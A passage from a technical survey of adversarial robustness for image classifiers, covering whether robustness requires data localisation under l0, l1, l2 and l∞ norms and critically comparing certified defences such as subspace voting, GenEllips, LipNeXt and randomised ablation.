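On MNIST, the limit is much lower. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for small changes to an image that alter which digit people see. For each image, their algorithm found a similar training image of another class, shifted or rotated it to align with the original, and copied parts of the difference into the original. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new label.

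| Attack on MNIST | Share that changed the human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| l0 | 55% |
| l∞, 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| l∞, 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l∞, 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| l∞, 0.4, by hand | 88% |

In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. The l0 theorem improves on the volume of A only at 33 or more changes, so human vision cannot give a useful bound for digits like that one.

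Nearly every random image is static, and people do not label static as a cat, a digit or anything else. Images that people recognise must therefore be rare in the pixel cube, whether or not people are robust. This argument for localisation is more direct than the theorem about changed pixels, and it is better evidence. Pal and colleagues explain what localisation means by noting that a random 224 by 224 image is extremely unlikely to be a natural one.

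### The same inference under l2

In 2023, Pal and colleagues argued from human robustness to l2 changes that the distributions behind MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet might be localised. This l2 version of the argument is stronger on the pixel cube, because the l2 limit on volume shrinks as exp(−πε²). That factor is about 0.46 at ε = 0.5 and 5 × 10^-13 at ε = 3. For a region that fills half the cube, the full limit is 0.105 at ε = 0.5 and 3 × 10^-14 at ε = 3.

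On a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of l2 length 3 can turn nine values from black to white or shift every value by two brightness levels. If people could still classify images correctly after any such change, their classes would have to be very small, but the l0 theorem would not require localisation if they could do so only when nine values changed. Tolerance of faint changes across the whole picture is therefore much stronger evidence of localisation than tolerance of a few altered pixels.

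But it is uncertain how far that tolerance extends. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, using changes of length 19 and 22. These lengths are upper limits on human robustness for those two pictures, so they also limit how small a volume the argument could establish. A radius of 19 would give about 10^-493 of a unit volume. The boxes around VegSeed classes filled far less, about 10^-34,900, even though each VegSeed input has less than a fifth as many values.

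For small images, the limits may be much lower. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of 32 by 32 photographs in 100 classes. Attacks that fooled the classifier by changing each value by up to 8/255 also changed what people saw "not infrequently". Such changes have an l2 length of at most 1.74. If they alter the human label, human robustness on those images cannot establish a volume below about 7 in a million.

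*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports human trials in which people identified most altered images as altered once the changes reached 4/255, and more than 80% at 8/255. They may still have recognised the objects, because people can notice a change without being fooled by it.

Nobody has computed the worst possible attack on human vision the way researchers do for networks. Pal and colleagues call human accuracy under l2 attack very good but imperfect, citing a study of people with limited viewing time. Attacks built for networks can also affect people, which adds to the doubt about how robust human vision is. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which images optimised to control adversarially trained networks also shifted human judgements.

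Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks and people put the boundaries between categories in the same places. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two of four robust ImageNet networks would confidently choose different classes. Sixty people chose between those two classes, with ten judgements per picture. On the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, each of the four matched individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched those individual choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Seventeen other robust networks, not used to make the pictures, agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average.

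These pictures were new images, not small changes to photographs, so the experiment does not measure human robust risk. It does show that robustness within a norm ball and agreement with people are separate properties, so researchers cannot use the radius a network withstands to estimate the radius people withstand.

The necessity theorems require only that some robust classifier exists, and it need not be human vision. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues examined a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an l∞ radius of 0.4, so its robust risk on the test set is at most 13%. People do much worse by the same definition, because robust risk compares every answer with the original label, and people gave most of the hand-altered digits a new label. On those digits, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The network is therefore better evidence than human vision that a robust classifier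 exists here, although people's answers are arguably the right ones.

An earlier study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), used 40 human evaluators and found the same conflict. A robust classifier gave the new human label for 38% of the altered digits that people had relabelled, while an ordinary classifier did so for 54%.

### Sufficiency for any distance

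The other half of the theory extends to other norms. For any distance d, if the data are strongly localised with parameters (ε, δ, γ) when expansions are measured in d, there is a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ under d. The 2023 proof still works because it uses only the triangle inequality, which holds for the number of changed values as well as for Euclidean length.

Pal and colleagues give an l0 example with two classes in small cubes at opposite corners of the input space. If the input space is an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the small cubes have sides of length 1/e, each class has density e^n. The impossibility bound of Shafahi and colleagues is then 1 − 2·exp(n − ε²/n), where ε is the number of changed values, and it is negative for every possible ε. The bright-or-dark classifier is always right on these classes. On CIFAR-10-sized images, it stays correct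 when up to 1,535 of the 3,072 values are changed.

The theorem holds for every distance, but the same data can satisfy its conditions for one distance and not for another. Two classes with a gap in the first value are robustly separable under l2 and l∞, but not under l0, which counts changed values, because changing that one value can turn an example of one class into an example of the other. The reverse is true of the two MNIST-sized classes separated by their number of bright values. A classifier can withstand changes to any 13 values, but many values in a typical image lie very close to the brightness threshold of one half. Pushing about 34 of them across it moves a typical dark image into the bright class, and this change has an l2 length of only about 0.15.

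The 3 that became a 5 after 20 changes may be a problem for the separation condition, because at ε = 10 it lies within 2ε of an image that people call a 5. However, the 3 counts towards γ only if the altered image belongs to the set chosen for the class of 5s, and that set has to contain only most of the digits that the data source produces. Tramèr and colleagues allow that people can agree on the label of an image that the data source would never produce. Their result therefore does not refute strong localisation on MNIST, but it shows that a robust classifier for the dataset can be wrong about images that people can read.

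### The pixel cube under four norms

The l0 theorem extends directly to l1. A value in the pixel cube can change by at most 1, so the l1 size of a change never exceeds the number of changed values. A classifier that withstands all l1 changes of size at most ε therefore also withstands changes to any ε values.

The l2 result gives a stronger l1 bound than the l0 theorem does. The l1 size of a change is at most √n times its l2 length, so robustness to l1 changes of size ε implies robustness to l2 changes of length ε/√n. The exponent is then πε²/n, more than three times the l0 theorem's. Shafahi and colleagues' inequality for general norms contains this bound.

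For l∞, the same inequality gives only the l2 limit. The table compares the norms for images with 3,072 values, assuming the classifier's region for the class fills half the cube. Each entry in the example column is for two actual classes that some classifier separates with zero robust risk at the stated radius, and gives the share of the cube that the smaller class fills. The l0 row uses Dai and Gifford's bound.

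| Norm and radius | Upper limit on the safe volume | Example | Radius that forces one in a million | Radius that forces e^{−n/10} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, 10 values | 0.5 | 0.35 | 148 | 690 |
| l1, 10 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 105 | 540 |
| l2, 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| l∞, 8/255 | 0.469 | 0.469 | Practically 0.5 | Practically 0.5 |

The l0 example separates the classes by the number of bright values, and the l1 and l2 examples separate them by average brightness. The l∞ example uses the two classes with a gap in the first value. Each of these classes fills ½ − ε of the cube regardless of the number of pixels, so l∞ robustness at a radius of 8/255 cannot require an exponentially small volume. Shafahi and colleagues noted that their weak l∞ bound is nearly tight, and at this radius the bound agrees with the example to three decimal places. At a radius of one half, an attacker can turn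 every image mid-grey, so no classifier can be robust on two classes.

This seems to contradict the 2023 paper, in which Pal and colleagues wrote that it is "not very hard" to extend their reasoning to general lp norms, so that any robust classifier would imply localisation. The Brunn–Minkowski step works for the ball of any norm. Under l∞ the ball is a cube, so the whole pixel cube can serve as the input space. But the proof also requires the margin. At an l∞ radius of 8/255, this means every pixel value must lie between 8 and 247 on the 0–255 scale. For CIFAR-10-sized images, those that meet this condition fill only about 10^-86 of the cube, whether or not a robust classifier exists. MNIST digits violate the condition because their backgrounds are black.

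Enlarging the input space to allow pixel values from −ε to 1 + ε restores the margin without restricting the data. The classifier first clips these values back to the range from 0 to 1, and it remains robust because clipping never increases the difference between two inputs. If its region for a class fills half of the larger cube, the Brunn–Minkowski argument limits the safe images to about 2^{−(1+2ε)} of the pixel cube, which is 48% for ε = 8/255. The exponentially small volume came from fitting the margin inside the pixel cube, and it disappears when the data may use the full range of pixel values.

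### Required and measured volumes

Robustness requires much less localisation than has been measured. For 32 by 32 colour images, the boxes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted around VegSeed classes have an average localisation exponent of about 2,460. If the region fills half the cube, robustness requires an exponent of 2.3 for an l2 radius of 0.5, 0.8 for an l∞ radius of 8/255, and 0.7 for ten changed values. The 0.7 comes entirely from the size of the region.

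Larger radii cannot raise the decay rates implied by the theorems to the measured class averages, which run from 0.80 to 2.91 per value. Every CIFAR-10-sized image lies within an l2 distance of 27.7 of uniform mid-grey, so no classifier can be robust on two classes at that radius. The l2 limit for a region of half the cube implies a rate of about 0.785 there. Under l0, any two images can be turned into the same image by changing no more than half the values of each, so robustness on two classes is impossible at that radius too. There, the theorem of Pal and colleagues implies a rate of 0.25, and Dai and Gifford's bound implies a rate of 0.5.

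The measured volumes must therefore have another cause, most likely the similarity of neighbouring pixels that Shafahi and colleagues pointed to in MNIST. Images in every class have this property, which fits the finding that whole datasets are nearly as localised as their classes.

Localisation is sufficient for a robust classifier under the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms, and under any other distance. On the pixel cube, it is also necessary under l0, l1 and l2, but robustness requires a decay rate of even 0.1 only when ε reaches about a fifth of the largest possible change. Under l∞, localisation is not necessary at any practical radius.

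No theorem yet shows that robustness at everyday radii implies that the data occupy a tiny volume. The bright and dark classes are a counterexample for arbitrary data, so such a theorem would have to assume something that holds for photographs but not for those classes, perhaps about how neighbouring pixels vary together.

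## Guarantees against l2 attacks built from subspaces and ellipsoids

Randomised smoothing certifies l2 balls for any classifier and any data distribution. If photographs lie in small, well-separated regions, a classifier built around those regions might give stronger guarantees. Two papers co-written by René Vidal test this idea. Pal and colleagues (2023) built a classifier for data near flat subspaces, and Emmanouilidis and colleagues (2026) built one for data that form Gaussian clusters.

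### Voting by reconstruction

The 2023 classifier relies on the assumption that the images in each class lie close to a low-dimensional linear subspace specific to that class. A new image should then be close to a linear combination of a few training images from its class. The classifier stores M labelled training images s_1, …, s_M as the columns of a matrix S and processes an input x in four steps.

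1. Reconstruct x from the training images. Among all coefficients c and errors e with x = Sc + e, choose those that minimise ‖c‖₁ + (λ/2)·‖e‖₂². The l1 term favours using few training images, and λ sets the price of an inexact reconstruction.
2. Switch to the dual problem, a maximisation with the same optimal value. It looks for the vector d that maximises ⟨x, d⟩ − ‖d‖²/(2λ), subject to |⟨s_i, d⟩| ≤ 1 for every training image. The constraints define a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Completing the square shows that the solution d* is the point of this polytope closest to λx.
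3. Find the active constraints. Each training image supplies two of the constraints, ⟨s_i, d⟩ ≤ 1 and ⟨−s_i, d⟩ ≤ 1. An image is active if d* meets one of them with equality. Only active images can contribute to the reconstruction.
4. Return the most common label among the active images.

The certificate follows from the geometry of the projection. Let F be the face of the polytope on which d* lies, without its edges. Let V be the cone of all combinations of the active vectors t_i (each is s_i or −s_i) with coefficients of zero or more. Every point f + v, with f in F and v in V, projects back to f. To see this, take any other point z of the polytope. Since ⟨z, t_i⟩ ≤ 1 = ⟨f, t_i⟩ for each active vector, ⟨z − f, v⟩ is at most zero, and so

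‖z − (f + v)‖² = ‖z − f‖² + ‖v‖² − 2⟨z − f, v⟩ ≥ ‖v‖².

Therefore, no point of the polytope is closer to f + v than f is. All inputs x′ for which λx′ lies in F + V have the same active images, so they get the same label. This certified region is a polyhedron and can be unbounded.

### The certified region in the plane

Suppose the training set consists of four points in the plane, ±e₁ = (±1, 0) in class 1 and ±e₂ = (0, ±1) in class 2. Let λ = 2 and x = (1, 0.1). The polytope is the square in which both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Its closest point to λx = (2, 0.2) is d* = (1, 0.2), on the right edge of the square. Only e₁ is active, so the classifier assigns x to class 1.

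All points with a first coordinate of at least 1 and a second coordinate below 1 in size project onto the same side. Dividing by λ gives the certified region of x, where the first coordinate is at least 0.5 and the second is below 0.5 in size. It is a strip with no limit in the direction of e₁. The strip is one of nine regions into which the classifier divides the plane:

| Size of first coordinate | Size of second coordinate | Active points | Vote |
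|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | Below 0.5 | e₁ or −e₁ | Class 1 |
| Below 0.5 | At least 0.5 | e₂ or −e₂ | Class 2 |
| At least 0.5 | At least 0.5 | One from each class | Tie |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | None | None |

The threshold of 0.5 is 1/λ, so a larger λ leaves a smaller area without a vote but also narrows the strips. The largest l2 ball around x inside its strip has radius 0.4, since the second coordinate can rise from 0.1 to just below 0.5. Pal and colleagues' general formula for this radius is wrong as printed, because it gives −0.1 for this example. Even a corrected version would be impractical for images, since it needs every corner of the face F.

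In this example, a simpler rule that picks the nearer axis certifies a larger radius. Class 1 lies on the horizontal axis and class 2 on the vertical axis, so the rule predicts class 1 wherever the first coordinate is larger in absolute value than the second. That region contains the whole strip, and the certified radius at x grows from 0.4 to 0.64. Under the paper's assumptions, the nearest-subspace rule can always be used, because the labelled training points of each class span its subspace. It would have been a natural baseline, but the experiments compare the method only with randomised smoothing.

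A strength of the polyhedral certificate is that a change perpendicular to all the training images cannot alter the vote, however large it is, because it leaves every product ⟨s_i, d*⟩ unchanged. Melamed and colleagues proved that ordinary networks are fragile in these directions.

### The comparison on MNIST

Pal and colleagues tested the classifier using 10,000 MNIST training images, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels and scaled to length 1, and set λ to 2. It classified about 97% of test digits correctly. A polyhedron has no radius to compare with a ball's, so they looked for changes that only one of the two methods withstands.

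In the first test, they attacked a smoothed network on 100 test images but kept every attack inside the polyhedron that the subspace classifier certifies. After each of 20 attack steps, they moved the altered image to the nearest point of that polyhedron. The smoothed network's accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, once the changes reached a length of about 0.4. The subspace classifier's accuracy stayed at 97% for attacks of every length.

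The second figure was certain in advance, because the attacks could not leave a region where the subspace classifier's answer never changes. The test does show that this region contains many images that fool the smoothed network but that people can mostly still read. A few of them could be either of two digits, so it is not obvious that the guaranteed answer is correct. A black-box attack also found changes that fool the subspace classifier, and Pal and colleagues note that a smoothing certificate can cover such changes, so neither method's certified region contains the other's.

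The smoothing baseline was weak. Its certified accuracy fell below 10% at a radius of about 0.06, which is about 0.54 in the usual units, where pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 90.2% for the original smoothing method on MNIST at radius 0.5. Part of the difference arises because Pal and colleagues estimated the vote share from only 100 noisy copies, which limits the certified radius to 1.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for 100,000 copies. They also acknowledge that they tuned neither method.

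They also smoothed the subspace classifier, and the smoothed version has an ordinary l2 radius. They present the combination as having the strengths of both methods, but the two guarantees belong to different classifiers. The polyhedron applies to the original vote among training images, and the ball applies to the vote over noisy copies of the input, which may pick a different class.

The main stated limitation is the assumption that clean training images lie exactly on the subspaces. The certificate doesn't depend on this, since the projection argument works for any set of training points. The assumption matters for accuracy because it makes the active images likely to share the right label. With about 1,000 training images per digit and 1,024 pixels per image, a little independent noise in each would make every class span nearly the whole space. Any digit could then be rebuilt almost exactly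 from images of the wrong class, and only the preference for small coefficients would favour the right class. The method is also slow, taking 11.7 seconds on one processor to find the active images for each input.

For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues applied the method to features extracted by a neural network, and again found robustness inside the polyhedra. But those guarantees only cover changes to the features, and a tiny change to the pixels might cause a large change in the features.

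### Projecting before smoothing

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) combines smoothing with information about the shape of the data. Its classifier projects an image onto a low-dimensional subspace fitted to the data, then adds noise within that subspace. If the vote certifies a radius r there, the guarantee covers every image whose projection moves by at most r. It therefore allows changes of any size perpendicular to the subspace, as with the 2023 polyhedra.

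They measured success by the volume of the certified region and reported gains of many orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A simplified case shows why the gains are so large. For CIFAR-10-sized images, a ball of radius 0.5 has a volume of about 10^-4390. A region that restricts 98 of the 3,072 values to a ball of radius 0.5 and leaves the rest free has a volume of about 10^-68. But an attacker who changes only those 98 values needs a perturbation of length 0.5 to leave either region. Adding noise to the whole image before projecting it would produce the same votes, so the method's l2 radius equals the one ordinary smoothing gives for the same projecting classifier. The volume gain protects only against attacks that leave the data subspace.

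### Gaussian classes and ellipsoids

Emmanouilidis and colleagues replaced subspaces with Gaussian distributions, for which they could write down the sets in the localisation theory explicitly. Let class i have mean μ_i and covariance matrix Σ_i in d dimensions. The natural set for the class is the ellipsoid

S_i = { x : (x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i) ≤ r² }.

No other set with the same share of the class has a smaller volume, because the density is higher everywhere inside the ellipsoid than outside it. The ellipsoid holds a share F(r²) of the class, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. It therefore holds at least 1 − δ of the class exactly when

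δ ≥ 1 − F(r²).

The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. For d = 2 and r = 3, 1.1% of the class lies outside the ellipsoid, so δ must be at least 0.011. The printed version would allow δ = 0, although no bounded set contains all of a Gaussian's probability mass. The second requirement is that the ellipsoid's volume, π^{d/2}·r^d·√det Σ_i / Γ(d/2 + 1), is at most C·exp(−a), where a is the localisation exponent.

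The classifier they built from these ellipsoids is called ELLIPS. It gives each class the score

−(x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i) − log det Σ_i + 2 log π_i,

where π_i is the share of the data in class i, and picks the highest. Statisticians know this rule as quadratic discriminant analysis. If the classes really are Gaussian, no classifier has a lower error rate on unaltered inputs.

### The closed-form radius

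Because the scores are quadratic, the effect of an attack on them is easy to bound. Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up at x. If an attacker moves x by a vector v of length t, the winner's lead over class i changes by two terms. One is linear in v and can cost at most 2ct, where c is the length of Σ_i⁻¹(x − μ_i) − Σ_w⁻¹(x − μ_w) and w is the winning class. The other is vᵀWv, where W = Σ_i⁻¹ − Σ_w⁻¹. If the smallest eigenvalue of W is −κ, with κ > 0, this term can cost at most κt². The lead therefore stays positive as long as m − 2ct − κt² does, which holds for every t below

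m / (c + √(c² + κm)).

If W has no negative eigenvalue, κ is zero and the radius is m/(2c).

Suppose that two equally common classes have means (3, 0) and (−3, 0) and unit covariance, and that x = (2, 0). The squared distances from x to the means are 1 and 25, so m = 24. The vector in the linear term has length c = 6, and κ = 0. The radius is therefore 24/12 = 2, which is exactly the distance from x to the boundary between the classes.

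Randomised smoothing of the same classifier certifies the same radius here. The vote share for class 1 is Φ(2/σ), so Cohen and colleagues' formula gives σ·Φ⁻¹(Φ(2/σ)) = 2 for any σ, apart from sampling error. Their formula is exact for a flat boundary, which is the worst case. The closed form is faster to compute and needs no sampling, but it certifies a larger radius only when the boundary curves or when several other classes share the remaining votes.

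With more than two classes, the theorem is needlessly loose because it combines the smallest lead with the largest c and the largest κ, even if they belong to different rival classes. Adding a third, equally common class with mean (−27, 0) to the example raises c to 30 and cuts the certified radius from 2 to 0.4, even though that class is much too far away to matter. Calculating a radius for each rival class and taking the smallest would restore the certified radius to 2 with almost no extra computation.

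Emmanouilidis and colleagues compared ELLIPS with the localisation theorem's guarantee, 1 − δ − γ, on synthetic data with two to ten Gaussian classes in the plane. ELLIPS did better throughout, as one would expect, because 1 − δ − γ comes from a general existence proof. The certified accuracy of ELLIPS was also close to its accuracy under attack.

In practice the classifier has to estimate the means and covariances from data. A theorem in the paper gives the number of samples needed to bring the estimated radius within ε of the true one as proportional to (d/ε)^{1/4}. But the proof bounds the error by a multiple of (d/n)^{1/4} for n samples, which implies a number proportional to d/ε⁴. For d = 128 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 1.28 million samples per class, compared with about six under the theorem's stated formula. The certificate does not depend on this theorem, because the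 derivation of the radius never uses the distribution of the data and so holds exactly for the classifier with estimated parameters. As with the subspace classifier, assumptions about the data's shape affect the classifier's accuracy but not the guarantee that its answer is stable.

### From Gaussians to photographs

The classes of CIFAR-10 are not Gaussian in pixel space. Emmanouilidis and colleagues therefore pass each image through a pretrained encoder f, a network that turns it into a short list of numbers, and apply ELLIPS to the result. They call the combination GenEllips. Suppose that near x the encoder stretches distances by a factor of at most L, its local Lipschitz constant. An attack of length t on the image then moves its encoding by at most L·t, so the certified radius for the image is the radius for the encoding divided by L. The constant must hold throughout the ball that it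 certifies, not just at x. (In the main theorem as printed, L multiplies only one of the two terms in the denominator, which would overstate the radius when L exceeds 1.)

The encoder is FARE-4, a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on attacked images so that its output would change little under attack. Emmanouilidis and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a small network with 128 outputs on top of it. The training objective pushes different classes towards perpendicular subspaces and penalises uneven spread within a class. For ImageNet, they added a penalty for departures from a Gaussian shape.

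Their main theorem covers encodings that are only approximately Gaussian. Let P be the true distribution of the encoded images and Q the fitted Gaussian mixture. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) measures how badly Q approximates P, and is zero if they are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(KL/2), so the share of points with a certificate under P is at least the share under Q minus √(KL/2). Strictly, this is not a bound on certified accuracy, because the proof does not establish whether the certified answers are correct.

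The bound is useful only when the divergence is small. A divergence of 0.02 allows a loss of 10 percentage points, 0.5 allows 50, and at 2 or above the theorem guarantees nothing. Small errors in many dimensions add up quickly. For a single Gaussian in 128 dimensions, if the true standard deviation were 1% larger than the fitted one in every direction, the bound would allow a loss of 8 percentage points. If it were 13% larger, the divergence would exceed 2.

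More fundamentally, the theorem is least useful for localised data, the kind that motivated the work. Pope and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs have fewer than 50 intrinsic dimensions. If photographs lay on a surface of so few dimensions, their encodings would fill no volume in a 128-dimensional space, because a Lipschitz function cannot raise the dimension of a surface. The divergence from any full-dimensional Gaussian mixture would then be infinite.

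Emmanouilidis and colleagues report no value for the divergence in their experiments. As evidence that the encodings are Gaussian, they report that all classes in both datasets pass Mardia's test, which checks for unusual skewness or heavy tails. Passing means only that the samples show no clear sign of either. But the benchmark results do not depend on the theorem, because measuring certified accuracy on a test set does not require assuming any distribution for the encodings.

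### Results for GenEllips

Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that GenEllips has a clean accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at l2 radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best figures among their baselines at those radii are 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%. GenEllips therefore leads by 18 points at 0.5, but by only 3.5 points at 0.25 and 1 point at 1.0.

On ImageNet, GenEllips reaches 45.7% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. DensePure, a 2022 method that uses a diffusion model to clean noisy copies of an image before classifying them, reaches 67.0% and 42.2% at the same radii. The paper presents GenEllips as a faster alternative because it takes 2.7 minutes per image, compared with 36.5 for DensePure.

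The first objection is that the Lipschitz constant is an estimate. Emmanouilidis and colleagues used CLEVER, a 2018 method that samples points near the image x, measures how steeply the network's output changes at each one, and extrapolates from the largest values to the maximum. A certificate needs an upper limit that no point in the ball exceeds, and sampling cannot supply one. Suppose a network is smooth near x but very steep beyond a flat boundary at distance 0.3. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point in the ball of radius 0.5 lies beyond that boundary with probability about 10^-300. No practical sample would include such a point, but an attacker following the gradient might reach one in a few steps. Randomised smoothing also relies on random sampling, but it estimates an average, for which a sample gives a valid confidence bound.

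A certificate is a proof, so the GenEllips figures are estimates of certified accuracy. Running strong attacks on the whole test set would be an easy way to check whether these estimates are badly wrong, since a successful attack on any image within its stated radius would refute that radius. The paper reports attacks on ELLIPS for synthetic data but gives no accuracy under attack for the photographs.

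The CIFAR-10 result is also in doubt because the radii may have been measured on enlarged images. CLIP encoders of this type take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the 32 by 32 photographs must be enlarged sevenfold along each side. If this is done by copying pixels, any change to an image becomes seven times as long in l2. A radius of 0.5 is a strong result on the original image, but a radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image corresponds to only about 0.07 on the original. It is unclear from the account of the experiments which size the radii refer to. On ImageNet, where the images need no such enlargement, GenEllips is not ahead. This is only circumstantial evidence that the CIFAR-10 radii refer to the enlarged images, since a thousand classes are also harder to describe with Gaussians than ten.

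The encoder also relies on extra data, since CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. FARE-4's adversarial training then made it somewhat robust before any ellipsoids were fitted. The results therefore cannot show how much the ellipsoids add. Measuring this would require keeping the encoder and replacing ELLIPS with an ordinary linear classifier, or smoothing the whole pipeline, which would also give it proved radii.

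### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The other main objection is that the baselines date from 2019 to 2023, and smoothing has improved since then. Hedayatnia and colleagues started from the standard method, in which a diffusion model removes the noise in a single step and a classifier labels the cleaned image. They noticed that the cleaned images differ systematically from real ones because the diffusion model misjudges the noise, and that the difference grows with σ. For each training image, they therefore searched for a noise pattern that increases the classifier's error on the cleaned image, and trained on the result.

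Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) removed the separate diffusion model in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. They trained one network to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to different images. After further training with labels, the network classifies a noisy copy in one pass. Their largest model takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph, so GenEllips no longer has a clear speed advantage, although the hardware may differ.

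Proved Lipschitz constants have also improved. By design, no layer of *LipNeXt* can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and nothing needs to be estimated. Most layers multiply by orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances exactly, or shift parts of the image sideways. The table compares the certified accuracy of these methods, in percent.

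| Method | Basis of the radius | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 1 | ImageNet, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEllips, Emmanouilidis and colleagues | Estimated constant | 84.5 | 78.2 | 40.5 | 45.7 | 31.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Smoothing | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 64 | 40 |
| Lei and colleagues | Smoothing | 73.4 | 61.4 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| *LipNeXt* | Proved constant | – | – | – | 22.4 | – |

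On CIFAR-10, *LipNeXt*, trained with extra images from a diffusion model, has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. If GenEllips's estimated constants are sound, its 78.2% at radius 0.5 is 22 points higher than *LipNeXt*'s accuracy at 0.42, which is a remarkable advance at small radii. The best smoothing results are better than GenEllips's at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 and at both ImageNet radii.

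Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, report 70.1%, 56.7% and 36.8% at the three CIFAR-10 radii, and 41.1% and 24.8% on ImageNet. These figures are lower and less secure. They argue that each block of the network at most doubles a distance, then apply the same limit to a whole stack of blocks. But Lipschitz constants multiply, so for ten such blocks the guaranteed limit would be a factor of 1,024. Smoothing alone cannot explain all the results either. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, it certifies nothing beyond a radius of about 0.95, yet they report 36.5% at radius 1 for that noise level.

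Comparisons across papers are rough even when the certificates are sound. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their 64% has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 73%. The set-up can matter more than the method. When Lei and colleagues reran DensePure with a smaller classifier, its ImageNet results fell from 67.0% to 38.4% and from 42.2% to 18.4%. Three papers report certified accuracies of 81.0%, 74.9% and 68.0% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 for SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the vote. This 13-point spread is much larger than GenEllips's 3.5-point lead over SmoothAdv at that radius.

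### Data shape inside the smoothing methods

The comparison between certificates that use the shape of the data and those that ignore it is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Cohen and colleagues' formula assumes nothing about the data, but the best base classifiers rely heavily on what natural images look like. For example, a diffusion model moves a noisy copy towards the images it was trained on, which exploits the fact that those images fill a small part of the pixel cube.

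Hedayatnia and colleagues collected figures on how much this helps. On MNIST at radius 1.25, the original smoothing method has a certified accuracy of 50.6%, and adding a diffusion model in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier raises it to 89.0%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1, the same addition raises it only from 22.0% to 23.0%. Training the classifier on the cleaned images raises it to 42.8%, and training it on the most harmful noise raises it to 46.6%. SmoothAdv reaches 39.6% without a diffusion model, so much of the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from training the classifier for its task. At small radii, the best methods without a diffusion model still have higher certified accuracy on both datasets.

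Ellipsoids could also be combined with proved constants by using a network like *LipNeXt* as the encoder. L would then be at most 1, and ELLIPS would give a deterministic certificate for every photograph, but accuracy would be lower. On ImageNet, the version of *LipNeXt* trained for radius 1 classifies 41.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, which is less than GenEllips's estimated certified accuracy at that radius.

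## Guarantees against changes to a few pixels built from boxes

Guarantees for l2 balls are of little use against an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. Turning five colour pixels from black to white is a change of l2 length 3.9, almost twice the largest radius in the comparison of l2 methods. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) converted the radii from Cohen and colleagues' smoothing into numbers of pixels. On ImageNet, the resulting certified accuracy was 22.6% for one changed pixel and zero for five. Methods designed for attacks on a few pixels reach about 60% at five pixels.

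Most of these methods take a vote among predictions that each use only some of the pixels, and their certificates assume nothing about the data. Box-NN, which Pal and colleagues derived from the localisation theory in 2024, instead compares the whole image with a set of labelled boxes. (All these methods count a colour pixel as one change, even if all three of its values change.)

### Votes from random pixels

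Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapted randomised smoothing by deleting pixels instead of adding noise. Their method keeps k randomly chosen pixels of the image, blanks out the rest, and labels the result with a base classifier. It repeats this for thousands of random choices and returns the most common label.

The certificate comes from counting. Suppose an attacker changes ρ of the image's N pixels. If a random choice of k pixels happens to miss all the changed ones, the blanked copy is identical to the one from the original image, so it gets the same label. The attack can therefore shift the vote share of any class by at most the probability that the choice includes a changed pixel, which is

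Δ = 1 − (1 − k/N)·(1 − k/(N − 1))·…·(1 − k/(N − ρ + 1)).

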